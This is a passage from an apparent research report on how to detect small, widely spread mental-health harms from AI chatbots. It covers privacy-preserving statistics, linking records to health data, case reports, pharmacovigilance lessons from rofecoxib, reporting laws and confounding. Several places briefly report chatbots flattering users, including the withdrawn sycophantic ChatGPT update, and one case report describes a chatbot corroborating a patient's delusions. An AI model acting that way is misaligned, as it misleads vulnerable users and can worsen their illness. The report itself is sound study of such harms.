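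SHIP can still miss rare categories. It admits a category from the data only if the number of conversations in it exceeds a noisy threshold. A model then suggests plausible categories that may have been missed, which helps with harms that someone could have guessed. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, even at ε = 10, because there are so many possible sequences that each one is rare. It would probably have the same difficulty with a belief that drifts over many turns, unless the analysts had defined drift as an attribute beforehand.

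Both guarantees apply to one conversation at a time. For a person with 20 conversations in the data, a limit of e^1 per conversation becomes e^20, or about 485 million, for all 20 together. Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem for such systems.

### Noise on one number

Protecting a single count reduces sensitivity much less than protecting a set of descriptions. At OpenAI's published rate, about 840,000 of 1.2 billion weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. One person can change this count by at most one. If the company adds noise to the total just before publishing it, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people is enough for ε = 1. The count already varies by about 900 through chance, so the noise barely changes the smallest effect an investigator could detect.

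The noise grows if one person can affect many published numbers. With the simplest method, its standard deviation is

1.4 × k / ε,

where k is the number of counts that one person can change. A company that published the weekly total for a year, and wanted ε = 1 for the whole year, would have k = 52 and noise of about 74 people in each count. That is still small compared with 900. But suppose it also divided users into 1,000 equal groups and published only the group figures. Each group would have about 840 cases a week, with chance variation of 29, and the noise of 74 would now dominate. The smallest detectable change in one group from week to week would rise from 14% to about 37%. (More refined methods need less noise.) Differential privacy is therefore cheap for an effect on all users and expensive for an effect confined to one of many small groups.

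The cost is far greater if the company isn't supposed to learn anyone's true answer. In *randomised response*, each user's device adds noise before sending anything. It reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. This works like a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 73%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true share p from the reported share q:

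p = (q − 0.269) / 0.462.

Here the error rates are known exactly, so the correction introduces no bias. The trouble is chance. Of a million users, about 269,000 would report a sign of psychosis or mania, although only 700 have one. The standard error of the corrected share is

√( q(1 − q) / 1,000,000 ) / 0.462 ≈ 0.096 percentage points,

which is more than the 0.07% the company is trying to measure. Without noise it would be 0.0026 percentage points. Matching that precision would take about 1,300 times as many users, or 1.3 billion. If all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users took part, the smallest detectable change from one week to the next would be about 16%, compared with 0.4% without noise.

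The penalty is much smaller for a common outcome. If 10% of users have a symptom, randomised response needs only about 11 times as many users as an ordinary survey, which a large company could manage.

A chatbot company normally has the conversations on its own servers already, so it gains little by adding noise on the device to signs it could find there. Randomised response makes more sense for facts the company doesn't have, such as whether a user has recently been in hospital, though many of those facts are rare.

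### Joining chatbot use to health records

Comparing rates of illness takes data on both chatbot use and health, and nobody holds both. Developers know who used which model, when and how much. Hospitals and national registers record who fell ill or died, but generally not whether the person used a chatbot. Someone has to match the two sets of records person by person, which requires a shared identifier and a legal basis, often consent. For an effect on all users, matching records is a much bigger obstacle than noise.

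Anonymisation is also usually meant to prevent matching. Under Anthropic's standard, nobody should be able to match the data it releases to information about the same person held elsewhere. Each study draws a new random sample, and the company says it would reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported research that followed people over time. These rules protect users, but they prevent researchers from using the released data to study what happened to them.

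In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant judged 30 invented cases of data sharing. Participants found sharing more acceptable with consent, anonymisation or the removal of identifying details. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. This suggests that researchers can't count on a worthy purpose to make up for a lack of consent, though people may react differently to a real request than to a short description.

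The simplest approach is a consented cohort, whose members let researchers match their chatbot use to their health records. Suppose 500,000 people agree, and half of them use a chatbot. At the background rate in Jongsma and colleagues' review, each half would have about 67 first episodes of psychosis a year. The smallest increase the study could reliably detect would be about 55% after one year and 23% after five. That would be valuable, but the study could not reliably detect an increase of 1% or 5%. It could detect much smaller effects on a common outcome such as depression.

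People who consent to join a cohort may not be typical users. If a chatbot harms only a small susceptible group, and its members are half as likely as others to join, the cohort will show about half the excess illness it otherwise would, and detecting that excess takes about four times as many people. Asking for consent before anyone has fallen ill at least prevents the illness from influencing who joins.

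Companies have started to combine usage data with what people say about themselves. Anthropic's privacy notice for its interview studies lets the company combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use. The same arrangement could include a mood questionnaire, but it would miss a diagnosis that a participant doesn't know about or prefers not to mention.

Users can also export their chat logs and donate them to researchers, who then don't need the company's cooperation. Researchers can combine these logs with other data, as in the study that compared ChatGPT histories with depression scores. But exported histories lack any conversations the user has deleted, and people may be least willing to share the conversations that matter most.

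For larger groups, approved researchers can analyse the records in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system that doesn't let them take data out. The developer would send identifiers and a short record of exposure, such as days of use and model version, and the health service would send identifiers and diagnoses. A separate team would match the two sets of records and remove the identifiers before any researcher saw the result. The text of the conversations could stay with the developer, since dates and amounts of use are enough to compare rates of illness.

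Matching would still be imperfect, because a chatbot account may have only an email address and a nickname. Suppose half the population uses a chatbot, and the team fails to match half the users. Those users are counted as non-users and make up a third of that group. A true relative risk of 1.05 then looks like 1.033, and the study needs more than twice as many cases to detect it.

*Secure computation* uses encryption to let the two organisations calculate a joint result, such as the number of users with a given diagnosis, without either seeing the other's data. They can then add noise to the result, which at ε = 1 changes it by a person or two. This noise would not prevent them from measuring a small overall effect. They would still need permission and a common identifier, and errors are harder to find when nobody can inspect the matched records.

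Deletion limits all of these methods. If a company deletes conversations after a few months, they may be gone before a slowly developing illness is diagnosed. The company could keep a brief record of exposure for longer than the conversations, but that record is personal data too. Deletion by users can also bias the comparison. Suppose the true relative risk is 1.05, but 5% of the cases among users are missing because people who become ill are more likely to have deleted their accounts before the matching. The observed relative risk is then 1.05 × 0.95, or just under 1, which hides the harm.

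These datasets don't cover all use. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business accounts and customers with zero-retention agreements, under which the company doesn't keep conversations. They also excluded use through the API, which lets other companies build products on Claude. The published results would therefore have missed a therapy or companionship app built on the same model, even if its users were more vulnerable than people who use Claude directly.

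### Access for outside researchers

Anthropic's pilot gave each of three groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, results from about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only cluster descriptions and totals. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other control over the findings. It altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories in each study.

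The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude, the subject closest to thinly spread harm. Early results link their feelings to Claude's behaviour in the same conversation, but the design can't show how they felt a month later. METR's sample spanned the release of a new Claude model so that it could compare use before and after. The same design could reveal a sudden change in signs of distress, but only a large one. With about 190 severe cases in each of two samples of this size, the smallest detectable change is around 30%.

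The researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and hasn't decided how far it can expand it. Before the release, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a specific open-source project, so Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum sizes.

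This access depends on the company's goodwill. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act creates a legal right of access instead. Officially vetted researchers can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to mental well-being. The duty to provide data applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

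The Act treats a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do. A chatbot that searches the web is closer to a search engine, but designating it as one might not cover conversations that involve no search, which probably include many of the most personal ones. Even complete access under Article 40 would provide only the developer's half of the data. Researchers would still have to persuade a health service to supply the other half and find a lawful way to match the two.

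## Case reports, health records and reporting duties

Few researchers can match chatbot use to health records, so most of the public evidence of harm comes from cases that somebody noticed and wrote down. A careful report can show what the chatbot wrote, how the patient responded, and what else was going on in the patient's life, so that other doctors learn what to look for. For example, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that a chatbot was one of several influences on a patient's deterioration, but not the main cause.

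Case reports can't show how often a harm happens, because they don't show how many people used the chatbot, how many similar cases nobody reported, or how many would have occurred anyway. Suppose doctors send in 50 reports in one week of ChatGPT users who became psychotic for the first time, when 6,100 such cases would be expected by coincidence. If doctors report one case in a hundred, there were 5,000 cases, somewhat fewer than expected. If they report one in two hundred, the same 50 reports mean there were 10,000 cases, far more than expected.

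### Cases in the news

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for articles that linked a specific person's psychiatric crisis to a chatbot, and found 71 articles about 36 cases. The search went back to November 2022, but every article they kept appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, so the burst of coverage may reflect court filings more than a sudden rise in illness.

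The review's percentages are shares of articles, not of people. Of 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 concerned a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Since there were only 36 cases, some must appear in more than one article. The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. This doesn't show that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers, because newspapers are more likely to cover a teenager's death than a hospital stay, and a single death could account for several of the 19 articles.

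In Chung and colleagues' review of press articles, chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, and police or medical documents in only one. A chat log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of whether the person was already ill. More than half of the 71 articles gave no information about the person's mental health history, and only four mentioned any alternative explanation. Chung and colleagues present their review as a study of press coverage and warn that it can't be used to estimate risk.

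### Searching patients' records

Doctors write notes about their patients regardless of press coverage. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study that used such notes to look for harm from chatbots. The researchers searched about 10.7 million notes on 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that a chatbot had possibly harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5).

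The 38 recorded cases are 0.07% of the 53,974 patients, but the risk of using a chatbot can't be calculated from these figures because nobody knows how many of the patients used one. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so they would have missed many cases. If a fifth of the patients used a chatbot and staff recorded one harmful case in ten, there would have been 380 cases among about 10,800 users, or 3.5%. But the notes don't show what would have happened without the chatbot, so the number of patients it harmed could be well below 38.

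The study also found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company, something like talk therapy, or understanding their symptoms. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. These counts don't show that harm and benefit were about equally common, because staff may be much more likely to record one than the other.

Mentions of chatbots in the notes increased over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, told Aarhus University that part of the increase in harmful cases was probably due to greater awareness among staff. If chatbots harmed 100 patients in each of two years, and staff recorded 5 of them in the first year and 15 in the second, recorded harm would triple with no change in actual harm. Østergaard also thinks there are many more cases than the notes record. He may be right, but we can't tell from the notes how many cases there are or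 whether the number is growing.

A newer American study has the same problem with its denominator. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a medical centre in Tennessee, but looked only at those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

| | Denmark | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
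| Period | Sept 2022 – June 2025 | Dec 2022 – April 2026 |
| Patients in care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Possible harm of any kind | 38 (0.070%) | Not studied |
| Delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.020%) | 28 (0.013%) |

Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are 0.07% of users in a given week and 0.01% of messages. Bergson and colleagues say these figures converge, but there is no reason to expect them to agree, and we can't infer anything about risk from their similarity. The Danish figure of 0.07% is even closer to OpenAI's estimate for weekly users, although it includes eating disorders and other problems that OpenAI's estimate leaves out.

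Of the 28 patients in Tennessee, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose recorded AI use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible reason is that doctors take a fuller history when a patient first becomes psychotic, so they are more likely to hear about a chatbot. A further 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, which suggests such delusions can develop without it.

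In *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, Morrin plans a similar search of London patients' records to check how often they mention chatbots and which groups use chatbots. Such studies would be far more informative if clinics asked every new patient the same question about AI use and recorded the answer with a date. Researchers would then know how many patients were users, and the results would depend much less on staff awareness.

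### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators have long had to work with reports that come without a count of users. A safe drug that many people take can generate more reports than a dangerous one that few people take. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug, cites 727 reports of side effects in people for paracetamol in 2024 and 10 for the anti-inflammatory drug meloxicam. The difference is presumably because far more people take paracetamol.

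*Disproportionality analysis* gets around this by comparing shares of reports instead of numbers. The investigator asks whether an outcome makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about others. Suppose a regulator collects reports about chatbots and receives these (invented) numbers:

| | Psychosis | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
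| All other chatbots | 80 | 7,920 | 8,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (60 / 2,000) / (80 / 8,000) = 3% / 1% = 3.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.2 to 4.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If chatbot A gained twice as many users, or its users became twice as likely to report every kind of problem, the counts of 60 and 2,000 would both double and the ratio would stay at 3.

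However, the ratio changes if people become more willing to report one kind of problem. Suppose a newspaper publishes a story about chatbot A and psychosis, and 100 families respond by reporting episodes from previous years. Psychosis now makes up 160 of 2,100 reports, and the PRR rises to 7.6 although nobody else has become ill. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls this notoriety bias. According to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, lawsuits, social media and regulatory action can also change reporting rates, and several people may report the same case.

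Publicity can also hide a signal. If an update to chatbot A prompted 2,000 complaints about its tone, the share of reports about psychosis would fall to 60 of 4,000, and the PRR would fall to 1.5.

A small rise in a common outcome is difficult to detect even without publicity. If chatbot A increased its users' rate of psychosis by 5%, and people reported all cases equally often, the proportional reporting ratio would rise from 1 to 1.05. Detecting this with 80% power would take about 4,100 reports of psychosis for chatbot A and four times as many for other chatbots. Even then, the same result would appear if chatbot A were harmless but its users were 5% more likely to report a case of psychosis in particular.

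Comparisons within these databases can also miss a harm that all the products share. Tan and colleagues point out that the databases include only people who took a drug, so investigators have to use reports about other drugs as the comparison group. If every chatbot raised the rate of psychosis by the same amount, comparing chatbots with each other would give a PRR of 1 for all of them.

Disproportionality analysis can therefore suggest what to investigate, but it can't measure how common a harm is or rank products by risk. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* cites a review of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality studies, which found that many overstated the evidence for a causal link or gave clinical advice that their data couldn't support.

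### Rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a useful test case because it raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common and have many other causes. Regulators approved the drug in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004. Researchers have since examined whether anyone could have detected the added risk sooner.

A warning came in 2000 from a trial called VIGOR, in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, another painkiller, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, but the trial had no placebo group to test this.

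The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial that compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 patients to see whether the drug could prevent bowel growths. The results, published in 2005, showed that 46 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. By the earlier formula, detecting an effect of that size takes about 27 background events per group, so the trial was only just large enough. Detecting a relative risk of 1.05 would have taken more than 600,000 patients.

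Researchers had to calculate the total harm because nobody could tell which heart attacks the drug had caused. In 2005, David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and colleagues estimated that there had been 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes their estimate as up to 120,000 cardiovascular events.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger worldwide figure of potentially 1.3 million, calculated by multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. That is probably too high, since patients in APPROVe could take the drug for up to three years and many ordinary users took it only briefly. But ordinary users were also often older and at higher risk to begin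 with, which would make the true number higher.

Doctors' reports did not reveal the problem in time. Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects and found no report of a heart attack on rofecoxib from before late 2003. They may have missed some earlier reports, because the search terms they list don't include plain "myocardial infarction", the medical term for a heart attack. The reports crossed the usual threshold for a signal only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn.

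About 93% of the 2,422 reports in the database by 2010 concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that people reported only after the risk had become public. The database's measure of signal strength, a cautious estimate of the ratio of actual to expected reports, rose from about 3 in late 2004 to 48 in 2006, when the drug had been off the market for two years. Patadia and colleagues attribute the increase to publicity and suggest that lawyers may have encouraged some of the reports.

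Health records did better. In a network of European databases covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found that rofecoxib's relative risk for heart attack was 4.5 by the third quarter of 2000, four years before the drug was withdrawn. But their method did not correct for confounding, and 4.5 is more than twice the relative risk of 1.92 in the APPROVe trial. Patients who received rofecoxib may have been more prone to heart attacks to begin with. The method also raised an alarm only if the relative risk was at least 2, so it would have missed a risk the size of APPROVe's.

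Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records and two methods with better comparisons. The first compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. Current users had 18% more such events than people who had stopped taking the drug, and the result was significant after three years of data. The second compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use some months earlier. This gave an increase of 83% overall, and the result was significant after two years of data.

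Comparing patients with themselves removes all differences between people that don't change over time, but it can exaggerate the risk of a new product. If the number of people taking a drug grows every month, patients are more likely to be taking it just before a heart attack than several months earlier, even if the drug is harmless. This may partly explain why the estimated relative risk was 3.94 after two years but only 1.83 over the whole period. A study of chatbots that used this method would have the same problem, because chatbot use is also growing.

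Admissions to two Boston hospitals also appeared to show the effect. According to *The Tell-Tale Heart*, inpatient stays for heart attacks there rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market, and closely followed national prescriptions for rofecoxib and the related drug celecoxib. But with a relative risk of 1.92, a fifth of the hospitals' background heart attacks would have had to occur among people taking the drugs to produce that rise. That seems too many, so something else probably contributed, possibly a more sensitive blood test for heart attacks that hospitals were adopting at the time.

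For the same drug, these estimates of the increase in risk range from 18% to several hundred per cent, depending on the method and the year. Health records can give early warning of a risk that nearly doubles, but if chatbots raised a risk by 5%, the increase would be too small to distinguish from the differences between methods.

### Incident databases and reports from users

Most public records of AI incidents start from the news. The crowd-sourced AI Incident Database combines all articles about one event into a single entry. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the database's count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 by October. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise and that the news covers only a fraction of the harm.

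An entry in such a database doesn't have to be a single event. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) records the Danish study as an incident. According to an AI-generated explanation on the page, chatbot use "directly led to" worsening illness and suicides, but the researchers had written that their notes were not evidence of a causal effect. The entry could be counted as one incident, 38 incidents or none.

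Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, is working with the AI Incident Database on ways to interpret its entries using techniques from disease surveillance, Booth reports. One standard technique estimates how many cases went unrecorded by comparing two lists. If one list has 40 cases, another has 50, and 20 are on both, the second list contains half of the cases on the first. It therefore probably contains half of all cases, which puts the total at about 100. This works only if cases end up on the two lists independently. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers will tend to share more cases, so the method will tend to underestimate the total. The method also doesn't help with a suicide or psychotic episode that nobody connected with a chatbot, because such a case has little chance of being on either list.

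Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose collecting reports from users instead. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could describe a bad experience, and the organisation in charge would look for patterns across the reports and act on them. They note that OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users in April 2025, about a week after its release, partly because so many users had complained online. That problem was funny and easy to show in a screenshot, so posts about it spread. Dai and colleagues want a system that also picks up problems that don't go viral.

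Dai and colleagues take as their model the US system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. After doctors noticed cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) following COVID-19 vaccination, an analysis of these reports helped show that the excess cases were mostly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner. Sorting reports about chatbots could also help find a group of users at especially high risk.

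Users can report a thinly spread harm only if they notice it and suspect the chatbot. If they reported 1% of all first episodes of psychosis among ChatGPT's users, there would be about 61 reports a week. If the chatbot raised the rate of first episodes by 5%, there would be three more reports a week, but chance alone varies the number by about eight. Over a year, the extra 160 reports would be enough to stand out from chance. But they would also appear if the chatbot were harmless and the share of episodes reported rose from 1% to 1.05%, which a single well-read article could cause. Some harms would produce no reports, such as a false belief that the user still holds.

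User reports work better for detecting sudden changes. If each report included the date and model version, a new model that upset many people would show up as a jump in reports within days, much too fast for a gradual change in awareness to explain.

### What the law requires companies to report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a government-run system in which developers must report certain incidents and users may do so. It advises starting with a short, precise list of harms, because systems in other fields have sometimes collected so many reports that important ones were missed. A short list is sensible for serious accidents, but it would probably leave out harms that look like ordinary illness. The California report also says that reporting can't replace randomised trials or large studies, and it cites evidence of low compliance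 even where reporting is compulsory.

Existing laws mostly require a company to identify a particular event. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, among other things, a death or serious harm to someone's health. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents. Article 73 adds a reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, but the Act's main rules for such systems have not yet taken effect and would not usually cover an ordinary chatbot.

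Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The link can be indirect, which seems to cover a chatbot's contribution to a suicide. But if a chatbot raises the rate of suicide by 5%, only about one suicide in 21 is an excess death, so without other evidence no single death would meet the standard. A company could therefore have good statistical evidence of thousands of extra deaths and still argue that it had no incident to report.

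California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is narrower still. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The 1,080 scattered deaths in the earlier example would not qualify. Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the thresholds in the European and Californian laws.

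Another Californian law, SB 243, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that it may also cover general ones like ChatGPT. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. They must give the total number of times they referred users to a crisis service and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Operators don't have to show that a chatbot harmed anyone, so these reports could include people whose cases would never count as incidents.

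The number of referrals has the same weaknesses as a count of flagged users, since it also depends on the classifier and on how many people confide in the chatbot. A company could lower its total by detecting fewer people in distress, which is the opposite of what the law is meant to achieve.

The state could make the totals more useful by also requiring the number of users by age and sex, their total months of use, and the dates when the company changed its model or classifier. Drug companies already have to include an estimate of how many patients have taken a medicine in their periodic safety reports. With these figures for chatbots, a regulator could calculate how many suicides or psychotic episodes to expect among users, but it would still need health records to count how many there were.

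## Separating the model's effect from who uses it

Suppose a regulator obtained both counts and found 5% more first episodes of psychosis among ChatGPT's users than the background rate predicts. The chatbot may have caused the extra cases, but the same excess could appear among users of a harmless chatbot.

Distressed people may seek out chatbots, which are cheap, patient and available at night. Epidemiologists call this *reverse causation*, because the distress leads to the use. Early illness can also increase use, as in the earlier example of people who chat all night because they are becoming psychotic. A third factor may also cause both distress and use, which is called *confounding*. Someone who loses a job, for example, may become depressed and have more time to spend online.

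A real effect can exist alongside any of these. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use then deepened their isolation. A survey of such users would find a strong link between companion use and loneliness, but the companions would have caused only part of that loneliness.

### A survey of 20,847 adults

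*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey on this question, shows how hard the explanations are to separate. In April and May 2025, 20,847 people reported online how often they used AI and completed a standard depression questionnaire. Scores range from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Among the 10.3% who used AI every day, 32.0% scored 10 or higher, compared with 25.9% of everyone else.

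Daily users were younger, more often male and better educated than other people, and 34% of them had household incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 18% of the rest. Some of these differences would tend to raise the depression rate among users and others would lower it, so confounding could have exaggerated an effect of AI or hidden one.

Perlis and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, suburb or rural area. Depression scores were still 1.08 points higher among people who used AI once a day than among people who never used it, and 0.86 points higher among those who used it several times a day. Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 15% to 46%). Also adjusting for social media use made no difference, so daily AI use wasn't simply a sign of being online a lot.

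However, the survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it can't show which came first. The same answers can be read in the other direction, since about 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of other people. An odds ratio can't show the direction either, because it has the same value whichever is the cause. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither. They also lacked data on earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which could affect both AI use and depression.

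Personal use was associated with higher depression scores, while use for work or school was not. This difference doesn't settle whether chatbot use causes depression either, because it would make sense if confiding in a chatbot made people unhappy or if unhappy people were more likely to confide in one.

Surveys elsewhere have found other patterns. *Beyond Frequency* found no link between depressive symptoms among Chinese university students and how often they used AI overall. Using it to search for information was associated with fewer symptoms, and using it for chat or companionship was associated with more. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. Chatbots may affect these groups differently, or different sorts of people in each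 group may choose to use them. More surveys of the same design would not distinguish between these explanations.

Following people over time helps somewhat. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots later had more social anxiety, and more anxious students were later lonelier. But feeling supported by a chatbot in the second survey predicted less loneliness in the third. These patterns may reflect lasting differences between students, such as shyness, rather than changes that chatbots produced. A statistical model that can separate the two failed to reach a stable solution on these data.

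An investigator who worries that early illness may lead people to use chatbots can ignore use in the six months before a diagnosis and count only earlier use. This requires dated records, which a one-off survey such as Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026) can't provide. This approach would also miss any harm that takes less than six months to develop.

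### Why small effects are fragile

No study can measure every confounder, but an investigator can calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a confounder is *a* times as common among users as among non-users, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. The largest relative risk it could create for a harmless chatbot is

ab / (a + b − 1).

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, set *a* and *b* equal and ask how large both must be to account for the observed relative risk (RR). They call the answer the *E-value*. Solving E² / (2E − 1) = RR gives

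E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) ).

| Observed relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 1.2 | 1.69 |
| 1.5 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 3.41 |

To explain away a doubling of risk, a confounder would have to be 3.4 times as common among users as among non-users and also multiply the risk by 3.4. Few confounders are that strong, and researchers would probably already know about one that was. For a relative risk of 1.05, both figures need only be 1.28.

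The E-value describes the worst case, and a typical confounder of that strength would cause less bias. But stronger confounders are easy to imagine. Suppose 32% of users and 25% of non-users are lonely, and loneliness doubles the suicide rate. Even if the chatbot were harmless, its users would then have a suicide rate about 1.06 times that of non-users (1.32 / 1.25). Adjusting for loneliness would reduce this bias but not eliminate it, because a short questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. If a fifth of the bias remained, it would be about as large as a 1% effect.

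In Perlis and colleagues' survey, where depression was common, an odds ratio of 1.29 corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2 and an E-value of about 1.7. The rougher conversion that VanderWeele and Ding suggest for common outcomes gives an E-value of 1.5. Past depression could explain the whole association if it tripled the risk of present depression and 34% of daily users had a history of it, compared with 20% of other people. That imbalance is large, so past depression alone is unlikely to explain the association. But it could do so in combination with other confounders and with depressed people turning to AI.

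The E-value depends on the size of the relative risk, not the number of people studied, so a larger study doesn't raise it. VanderWeele and Ding suggest that if researchers expect an effect with a small E-value, it may be best to wait until they can afford a randomised trial instead of running an observational study. They also warn that a small E-value is not evidence that the effect is absent. A confounder as strong as the E-value could make a chatbot with a true relative risk of 1.05 look harmless.

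### Compared with what?

Even with no confounding, the relative risk depends on what the investigator compares the chatbot with. Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that this choice can change both the size and the sign of the effect. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or being alone with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the people who talked to GPT-3 and those who talked to a stranger, but didn't fall in the other two groups. So talking to GPT-3 looked helpful compared with watching YouTube, but no better than talking to a stranger.

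Tappin argues that the effect on society should be measured against what people would otherwise have done. Suppose 10% of people feel worse after an evening with a chatbot, 12% after an evening alone, and 8% after calling a friend. If 30% of chatbot users would otherwise have called a friend and the rest would have been alone, 10.8% would have felt worse without the chatbot, so it helps on average. If 70% would have called a friend, only 9.2% would have felt worse without the chatbot, so it does harm on average.

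Nobody has good data on what chatbot use replaces. Experiments in which people give up AI, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, let participants fill the time as they normally would, so they approximate the right comparison without anyone having to specify it. Laws can also leave the comparison undefined. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation that leads people to harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken, but Tappin notes that it does not define "otherwise".

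Comparing two versions of a model avoids much of this difficulty because the users of one version are usually similar to those of the next. A company can also act on the result by changing the model. Tappin makes this point about a study in *Science* in which people discussed a real personal conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. In his view, the study measured the difference between the two chatbots well but didn't show that talking to the sycophantic one was worse than talking to a spouse, who might also take the user's side.

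Comparing versions of a model, like comparing reports about different chatbots, misses any harm that both cause. Investigators also have to compare what happens to users, because grading the replies doesn't measure that. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) graded several generations of OpenAI's models on how they handled mental health conversations and found that GPT-4o gave the safest advice, yet OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users.

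### Comparing people with themselves
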